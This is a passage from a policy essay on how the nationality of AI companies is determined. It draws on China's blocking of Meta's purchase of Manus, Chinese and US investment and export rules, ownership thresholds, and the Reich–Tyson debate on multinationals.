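2. *Ordinary review.* This takes up to 30 working days.
3. *Special review.* If concerns remain, the office has another 60 working days, which it can extend.

The total is 105 working days, or about five months. The office can approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and its decision cannot be appealed. If a prohibited deal has already closed, the buyer must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal.

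The 2021 rules set no fine for failing to file, and Withers reports that before the Manus case, most foreign investors and their advisers saw limited benefit in filing. State-affiliated commentary says neither Meta nor Manus filed. Manus was the first foreign acquisition that China publicly blocked under the rules, although companies may have changed or dropped other deals after private talks with officials.

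China's written rules subject fewer small foreign stakes to review than CFIUS's rules do. A foreign fund that bought 3% of a Chinese chatbot developer and got an observer seat on its board would probably not have actual control, whereas the same rights in an American developer could make the purchase a covered investment. Chinese officials can stop such a purchase in other ways.

### Which links to China were enough?

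Nobody outside the government knows exactly which of Manus's links to China gave Beijing authority over the sale, because the decision does not list them.

| Link | Where it began | Position when Meta bought Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | China | Based in Singapore |
| Staff | Mostly in China | All 105 employees abroad |
| Code | Early version written in Beijing | Development concentrated in Singapore |
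| Data | Reportedly partly from China | Storage and content not public |
| Companies | Beijing | Singapore headquarters, with Chinese companies still in existence |

Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* translates the fullest semi-official explanation of the case, which came from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The account quoted a lawyer who named technology, talent and data as the main risks. It said reviewers may "look through" a Singapore company if all three came from China and the sale would transfer important capabilities abroad.

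Zhou and Dong, lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, argue that Manus moved its algorithms, data and research team out of China without the necessary approvals, so these still counted as the assets of a Chinese company. By their account, Meta was therefore indirectly buying Chinese assets. They think the earlier move to Singapore did not itself trigger a security review, because Chinese founders still controlled the business.

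This theory has two weaknesses. First, a company that breaks an export rule normally faces a penalty, but the breach does not usually void the transfer of assets. Second, it has not been proven that Manus needed an export licence. China's catalogue of restricted technologies covers some AI, but Chambers and Partners points out that one relevant entry applies only to speech and interaction technology for Chinese and minority languages. Withers thinks Manus's reasoning engine probably fell under another entry, for personalised recommendations. That is doubtful, since a program that plans and carries out tasks is not obviously a recommendation service.

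China could have made the simpler argument that its review already covered foreign purchases of offshore companies that own Chinese businesses. Chambers and Partners' *Investing In... 2026* (2026) says such deals were less likely to need a formal review, but the argument could have been enough if Meta acquired Manus's remaining Chinese companies along with the rest. However, the public explanations barely mention those companies, and officials would probably have objected just as much if Manus had closed them before the deal.

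China also had practical power over both the founders and Meta. The two founders were in the country when the NDRC questioned them, and Meta reported about $18 billion in 2024 revenue from customers in China. Founders who stayed abroad and an American buyer with no Chinese customers would have had less reason to obey.

### Closing the way out

Since July 1, 2026, a new regulation has covered the route Manus took out of China. Investors going abroad need a licence to move restricted technology, and this now explicitly applies to relocating technical staff, giving guidance across the border or training people overseas. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) says some investors had previously regarded these methods as a legal grey area.

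The regulation applies to individuals living in China as well as companies, so founders cannot avoid it by holding the shares themselves. Officials can also order them to sell an investment after a deal has closed. Some details of the new review are still unsettled. In August the NDRC published a draft that would extend its own outbound investment rules to individuals, according to Caixin's *China's Draft Outbound Investment Rules Target Individuals, Tighten Oversight* (2026).

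The regulation makes leaving harder mainly for companies whose technology or data China already restricts. Beijing may extend those restrictions. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about new limits on overseas access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

### Offshore companies and ownership limits

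China keeps a "negative list" of industries in which it restricts or bans foreign ownership. The list had shrunk to 29 items by March 2026, according to MLex (2026), and does not include AI development. However, a developer that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public generally needs an internet services licence, and foreigners can usually own no more than half of a company that holds one. They may not own online news or publishing businesses at all.

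For more than two decades, Chinese internet companies have used contracts to get round these limits. The arrangement is known as a variable interest entity, or VIE. Suppose the founders of Lantern, an invented Beijing developer, want foreign capital:

1. They keep all the shares in Lantern, which holds the Chinese licences.
2. They set up a parent company in the Cayman Islands and sell shares in it to foreigners.
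3. The Cayman company sets up its own subsidiary in China, usually through Hong Kong.
4. Lantern agrees to pay its profits to that subsidiary as service fees. The founders also sign over their votes in Lantern and give the subsidiary an option to buy their shares.

A foreign fund that pays $100 million for 10% of the Cayman company has a claim on 10% of any profits the contracts deliver, but owns none of Lantern. If the founders break the contracts, the Cayman company may have to ask a Chinese court to enforce an arrangement designed to avoid Chinese law. Alibaba's foreign investors discovered a related risk in 2011, when Yahoo, which owned about 43% of Alibaba, disclosed that the payments business Alipay had moved to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma said Alipay had to move to get a Chinese licence. The shareholders later agreed on compensation.

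Regulators are now discouraging offshore parents, with or without such contracts. China's securities regulator has asked some "red chips", companies that list through an offshore parent, to dismantle this structure before listing in Hong Kong. Withers reports that only one red chip got clearance in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 in a similar period of 2025. The Shanghai developer StepFun is moving its ownership back to mainland China, which could take months and bring a large tax bill.

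### State shareholders and American money

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao chatbot, shows how little control foreign shareholders may have. The company has said that global institutional investors own about 60% of its Cayman parent. A Chinese state entity owns 1% of an important Beijing subsidiary, but that stake came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Like the American government's golden share in US Steel, it gives the state more influence than its financial stake alone would.

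Other state investors invest larger sums. In 2025, funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu together put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Zhipu. They invested both for profit and to bring AI businesses to their cities.

In April 2026, three days before the Manus decision, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private companies to reject American capital unless they had explicit approval. The companies included StepFun and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Regulators had also decided that ByteDance should not let existing shareholders sell shares to Americans without permission.

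The NDRC denied part of this. Deng's *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'* quotes its spokesman, Li Chao, as saying the agency had "never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment". His statement does not quite contradict Bloomberg's account, which described an approval requirement for American money, not a ban on all foreign money. Such guidance could cover the small stakes that the formal security review misses, but without published rules an investor cannot tell which deals need permission or how to get it.

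### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and the Shanghai developer MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026, and each raised roughly $600 million. Zhipu is a mainland company that sells "H-shares", which trade in Hong Kong and are open to foreign investors. MiniMax instead has a Cayman parent, a structure that regulators have since discouraged. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority was among the buyers in MiniMax's offering.

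Listing in Hong Kong lets these developers raise foreign money while spreading the shares among many investors. China's rules let it review share purchases on an exchange for security risks, so a foreign investor could not count on buying up enough shares to gain control. American rules also allow Americans to buy these shares, which makes the stock market the easiest remaining way for them to invest in Chinese AI developers.

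### A Chinese CFIUS, or a claim on companies that leave?

Supporters of the decision say China did what the United States would have done. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Kenneth Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Chinese firm JunHe, compares the review to CFIUS because in both, officials look past a deal's legal form and have wide discretion. The United States has also ordered buyers to undo completed deals, including ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok.

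However, Musical.ly had American users, data and continuing operations, whereas Manus had moved most of its business out of China. The closer American precedent is Aixtron, a German maker of chip-making equipment that a Chinese fund tried to buy in 2016. President Obama blocked only the purchase of Aixtron's American business, and the whole deal then collapsed. China instead ordered Meta and Manus to undo their entire deal, and the semi-official explanation relied on where the technology and team came from.

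Suppose Tamarack, the invented American developer, moved to Singapore, closed all its American operations and later sold itself to a Chinese company. CFIUS would probably have no authority over the sale, because it would not include an American business. The US government could still punish Tamarack if it had broken export controls during the move. If China would block the equivalent sale of a Chinese-founded company, it is claiming broader authority over such sales than CFIUS does.

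The two readings give founders different advice:

| Founder's question | If China is copying CFIUS | If China claims companies that leave |
|---|---|---|
| Would a complete move end Chinese review of a sale? | Probably, if it broke no export rules | No, if the technology began in China |
| Can foreigners buy a small stake? | Usually | Perhaps, but American money may need approval |
| Can a foreign technology company buy the business? | Sometimes, with conditions | Rarely, if it is a major American rival |
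| When is it safest to move? | Well before a sale | Before developing the product in China |

The Manus decision alone fits either reading, because the company still had Chinese subsidiaries and had moved only months before the sale. The explanation from state-affiliated media and the July regulation make the broader one more likely. A better test would be the sale of a company that left China years ago and kept no business there. A sale of HeyGen, a video-generation company that began in Shenzhen and moved to Los Angeles before Manus launched, would come close to that.

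Until such a case arises, a cautious founder should assume that moving to Singapore will not make a later sale to an American company safe. Zhou and Dong say Chinese AI companies can still seek foreign money and customers if they keep control of their ownership and key technology. But a founder who hopes to sell to an American company may instead start the business abroad, and China would then lose the company before it had done any work there.

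## What makes an AI company American, Chinese or French?

An AI company can have more than one nationality, depending on the test. Governments look at where it is incorporated, where its head office, staff and computers are, who owns it and makes its decisions, and which states can give it orders. Anthropic and xAI are American by nearly all of these tests, while Mistral, Google DeepMind and Manus get mixed results. Under some rules, the answer depends only on whether certain owners hold half the company. That test is simple but can be badly wrong about who runs the company. For national security, the states that can compel the company usually matter most.

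### Vernon, Reich and Tyson

The economist Raymond Vernon led a Harvard study of 187 large American multinationals and published its main results in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) explains that Vernon thought companies and governments were both "at bay", although his book's title sounds like a prediction that companies would defeat governments. A multinational seeks profit around the world and answers to its shareholders, while a government has many goals, answers to its citizens and has authority only inside its borders. Vernon considered both legitimate and expected them to keep clashing.

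In 1981 he restated the central problem as what governments should do about companies that act as "conduits" for the influence of other governments. In 1982, for example, President Reagan forbade the foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The French government ordered one of them, Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors anyway. It did, and the US government cut it off from American technology until Reagan lifted the sanctions that November.

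Robert Reich, then at Harvard and later President Clinton's labor secretary, compared two imaginary companies in "Who Is Us?" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1990). Corporation A has American owners and an American head office but does most of its research and manufacturing abroad. Corporation B has foreign owners but does most of its work in the United States. Reich thought Corporation B mattered more to America's future because its American workers gained skills that would stay in the country.

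Laura Tyson, an economist who later chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, replied in The American Prospect that companies like A and B hardly existed. In 1988 American multinationals still had 78% of their assets and 74% of their employees at home. American companies did only 8.6% of their research spending abroad. Foreign companies' American branches resembled domestic firms in pay, output and research per worker, but they imported about two and a half times as much.

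Reich's rejoinder in The American Prospect (1991) called her figures circular, since statisticians class a multinational as American because most of its business is in America. He also noted that research spending had grown by 33% abroad in two years, compared with 6% at home. The circularity objection is weaker than it looks, because a company could have American owners and an American head office while employing most of its people elsewhere, as Corporation A does. It was therefore worth checking how many companies fit that description.

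Tyson also argued that a foreign company might drive out or buy its American rivals and then control the supply of something important. She cited evidence that Japanese memory chip makers had used their control of supplies against foreign computer companies in 1987 and 1988. She thought foreign companies would never be fully interchangeable with American ones for military purposes, though she conceded that control of production sometimes matters more than ownership. Reich wanted to address the same risks with competition law and requirements to keep research in the country, applied equally to American and foreign companies.

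Tyson and Reich still held their positions in 2005. Tyson (2005) reported that American multinationals still had 74% of their employees at home in 2001, while Reich thought he had, if anything, understated the trend. In 1991 Tyson had written that the domestic share of employment had risen since 1977, but in 2005 she put the 1977 share at nearly 78%, which would mean it had fallen. Changes in how the statistics treat partly owned subsidiaries may explain the discrepancy. The change was small in either version, so Tyson was right that it was slow.

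Two of Reich's assumptions fit AI companies poorly. He wrote that "Money is unpatriotic" because it goes wherever returns are highest, but much of the foreign money in frontier developers belongs to states, which may want more than returns. He also assumed that people are relatively immobile, but Manus moved its core staff from China to Singapore in one summer. If a country judges an AI company's nationality by where its researchers work, that nationality may therefore change faster than the company's ownership.

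### Six tests

The tests in use come from different areas of law and policy, and each suits a different purpose.

- *Place of incorporation.* This usually decides which country's company law applies and which government can bring an international claim for the company. In 1970 the International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim on behalf of the Belgian shareholders of Barcelona Traction, a power company operating in Spain, because it was a Canadian corporation.
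- *Head office.* This is where the top managers work, and it is harder to move than a legal seat. US outbound investment rules count a company with its headquarters in China as Chinese.
- *Owners.* They receive the profits, so this test suits questions about who gets rich from AI.
- *Control.* In 1916 Britain's highest court held that a company incorporated in England could count as an enemy because Germans controlled it. CFIUS still looks for control today.
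- *Staff and computers.* Reich's test covers the skilled staff. An AI developer also needs data centres, which can be in a different country from its researchers.
- *Compulsion.* A state may be able to make the company hand over information, stop serving customers or undo a sale.

| Test | Anthropic | xAI, within SpaceX | Mistral | Google DeepMind | Manus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Delaware | Texas | France | England; parent in Delaware | Offshore parent with Singaporean and Chinese companies |
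| Head office | San Francisco | Texas | Paris | London; parent in California | Singapore |
| Owners | Mostly American | Mostly American | Dutch, American and French | Alphabet, an American company | Chinese founders and investors; full list not public |
| Control | Founders and trust | Elon Musk | French founders run it | Alphabet | Chinese founders run it |
| Staff | Mostly United States | Mostly United States | Mostly France | Britain and United States | Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco in late 2025 |
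| Computers | Mostly United States | Mostly United States; Saudi Arabia planned | Partly rented; campus near Paris planned | Google's worldwide network | Not public |
| States best placed to compel it | United States | United States | France and the EU | United States and Britain | China and Singapore |

Foreign shareholders barely affect whether the American developers count as American. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation run from San Francisco, and the stakes held by Abu Dhabi and Singapore do not change its result on any test. xAI would look less American if it trained important models in Saudi Arabia. In Vernon's "obsolescing bargain", a government courts a foreign company until the company has built something it cannot take away, and the government can then demand more. A company's computers could likewise give a host state power over it, even if its results on the other tests stayed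 the same.

Mistral is French on most lines, but ownership is the exception. The public does not know whether French owners hold a majority.

For several years after Google bought it, DeepMind was close to a British example of Corporation B, because it was American-owned but did most of its research in London. Britain gained what Reich would have hoped for, including highly skilled jobs and a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on proteins. Tyson's worry also came true, because a company in California now makes the decisions about selling the technology to armies. The comparison became less exact in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its own AI laboratory, much of which was in the United States.

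The criteria for nationality conflict most in the case of Manus. When Meta bought it, Manus would have counted as Singaporean based on its head office and staff, and the sale gave it an American owner. China nevertheless ordered the parties to undo the deal.

### Rules that stop at 50%

An official who approves thousands of shipments cannot apply six tests to every customer, so many rules use a percentage of ownership. The US Commerce Department's version is the affiliates rule, which its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, set out in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The rule concerns the Entity List, the trade blacklist that includes the Chinese developer Zhipu.

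Before the affiliates rule, the restrictions on a blacklisted company covered its branches, but not its legally separate foreign subsidiaries unless officials listed them by name. A blacklisted company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and order American goods through it. Under the rule, a foreign company automatically faces the same restrictions if blacklisted companies together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. If one owns 35% and another owns 15%, the rule applies, and the company faces the stricter of the two owners' restrictions.

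The rule passes on an owner's blacklisted status, not its nationality. A Singapore company wholly owned by Zhipu would face restrictions, but one owned by an unlisted Chinese company would not, at least under this rule. The agency expected the change to the Entity List to produce only about 170 more licence applications a year. Exporters might still have a lot of work, because they must find out who owns their customers and are liable even for mistakes made in good faith.

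The rule took effect at the end of September 2025. About six weeks later, on November 10, the department suspended it for a year as part of a trade deal with China, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025). It remains suspended in December 2026 because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to January 10, 2027. The rule will return then unless the department acts again.

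China extended its own concession by two months at the same time. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) linked the move to the latest trade talks with Washington. The matching timetables suggest that the affiliates rule has become a bargaining chip. If so, a subsidiary's status may change with trade negotiations even if its owners stay the same.

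Anthropic made a similar rule for its customers. It already refused to serve China, but Chinese companies could use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route in September 2025 by barring organisations controlled from places where it does not sell. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places.

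The policy combines three of the tests. Anthropic justifies it by arguing that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. The policy identifies such companies first by where their owners are headquartered and then by the size of the owners' stake. The Decoder reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be among those affected. The head office test matters for ByteDance because global investors own most of its parent company, so a rule that counted only shareholders' nationalities could have treated it as non-Chinese.

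Manus, which has used Claude in its product, is harder to classify. The Chinese investors in its October 2026 round would own about an eighth of the shares if Manus got the valuation it had reportedly sought. Its founder, Xiao Hong, has had a larger stake, but his shares might not count toward the 50% figure because he is a person, not a company with a Chinese head office. Anthropic could still refuse Manus under the general ban on companies under Chinese control. Anthropic's reasoning could extend to state companies in the Gulf, whose governments can also compel them, but Amodei was willing to sell Claude there.

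### Two chains of ownership

A 50% threshold is based on share ownership, but the danger usually comes from who makes the decisions. Ownership and control can diverge further when one company owns another. Suppose Lantern, the invented Beijing developer, is on the Entity List and the affiliates rule is back in force. Lantern owns part of a holding company in Singapore, which owns part of an AI laboratory in Tokyo.

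In the first version, Lantern owns 49% of the holding company. The rest belongs to hundreds of small investors who rarely vote, so Lantern chooses the directors. The holding company owns the whole laboratory. Lantern can therefore decide what the laboratory researches and who sees its results, but its 49% stake is below the threshold at the first step of the ownership chain.

In the second version, Lantern owns exactly 50% of the holding company, but a contract lets a Japanese partner choose all of the holding company's directors. The holding company owns 50% of the laboratory, and an American university owns the other half and runs it. Lantern cannot make decisions for either the holding company or the laboratory. The rule still treats the holding company as restricted, and the laboratory too, because a restricted company owns half of it.

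| | Lantern's stake in the holding company | Holding company's stake in the laboratory | Lantern's economic share of the laboratory | Who runs the laboratory | Automatic restrictions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 49% | 100% | 49% | Lantern | No |
| Second version | 50% | 50% | 25% | American university | Yes |

The rule would miss the first laboratory and restrict the second, where Lantern has no control and half as large an economic share. The Commerce Department partly allows for both errors. Exporters should treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning and investigate further, and officials can blacklist the first laboratory by name. The second laboratory can ask for an exemption. Anthropic's threshold is "more than" 50%, so it would give a different result in the second version, where the share is exactly 50%.

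A lower threshold, such as the 20% in the TikTok law, would catch more cases like the first, but also more like the second. A test of control would be more accurate than a percentage, but exporters would find it hard to apply. CFIUS can demand to see shareholder agreements, while a chip seller usually sees only what its customer chooses to show it. A fixed percentage therefore seems reasonable for ordinary sales if officials can correct it, but much less suitable for deciding whether a foreign state controls a frontier developer.

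### Do foreign shareholders make a company less American or French?

Foreign shareholders share in a company's profits roughly in proportion to their stakes. If foreign funds own 4% of Anthropic, they will receive about 4% of any dividends. Some people think of nationality the same way, so that each stake sold abroad makes the company a little less American or French.

Control does not change in proportion to foreign ownership. Anthropic's founders and trust choose its directors regardless of how many ordinary shares foreigners buy. DeepMind had foreign shareholders before 2014, but final decisions moved to California only when Google bought it that year.

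ByteDance is the hardest case for the view that a company's nationality depends on who owns it, because both Washington and Beijing treat it as Chinese despite its mostly global shareholders. Mistral is also difficult to explain, because France treats it as a national company and uses its models in the armed forces even though it has American and Dutch investors.

### Does the state that can compel a company settle the matter?

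Governments' power over AI companies explains two major events of 2026 better than ownership does. In April, China forced Meta to give up Manus, even though Meta owned it. In June, the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off for everyone. No Anthropic shareholder is known to have had a comparable effect.

The June order also fits Vernon's description of companies as conduits. The US government gave an order to Anthropic, in San Francisco, and customers in other countries lost a tool they relied on. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether their sales platforms and other software used the models, and to consider disabling those connections. Foreign customers were exposed to American power through their contracts with Anthropic, even if they owned no part of it and had no American owners.

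But more than one government can often compel the same company. The British government could restrict DeepMind's laboratory in Britain, and the US government could give orders to its parent company. The French and US governments gave Dresser France opposite orders, and either could punish it for disobeying. China could put pressure on Meta through its Chinese customers, but that does not make Meta Chinese. The United States can also put pressure on Mistral by restricting exports of Nvidia's chips, though few people would call Mistral American.

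A state's power to compel a company also depends on the other tests. Beijing could question Manus's founders because they had come back to China, and Washington could restrict Anthropic quickly because its managers, main offices and most of its computers are in the United States. If the people, offices or computers move to another country, the power may move with them. Compulsion is the best guide to what a government could do to a company today, but a weaker guide to where the company's loyalties lie or who benefits from its work.

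### Can a company have no single nationality?

Some companies, such as DeepMind, arguably have no single nationality. DeepMind was founded in Britain and has its head office there, but its owner is American and it has researchers in both countries. Whether "British" or "American" fits better depends on whether the question is about jobs, profits or military use.

This view fits Anthropic and xAI poorly, because nearly all the tests give the same result for them. Anthropic has shareholders in Abu Dhabi and Singapore and customers around the world, but that did not make it stateless. In June, neither those shareholders nor any other government could overrule the American order.

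It also does little to help officials who need one answer. An exporter must know whether to ship, and Anthropic must know whether to accept a customer. They can use different tests for different purposes, but then one agency may classify a company as Chinese and another as Singaporean, as could happen with Manus.

The Manus case also suggests that a company's mixed nationality may last only until governments disagree. Manus combined Chinese founders, a Singapore office and an American owner for four months before Beijing intervened. DeepMind has remained both British and American for more than a decade, but the two countries are close allies and have not publicly given it conflicting orders.
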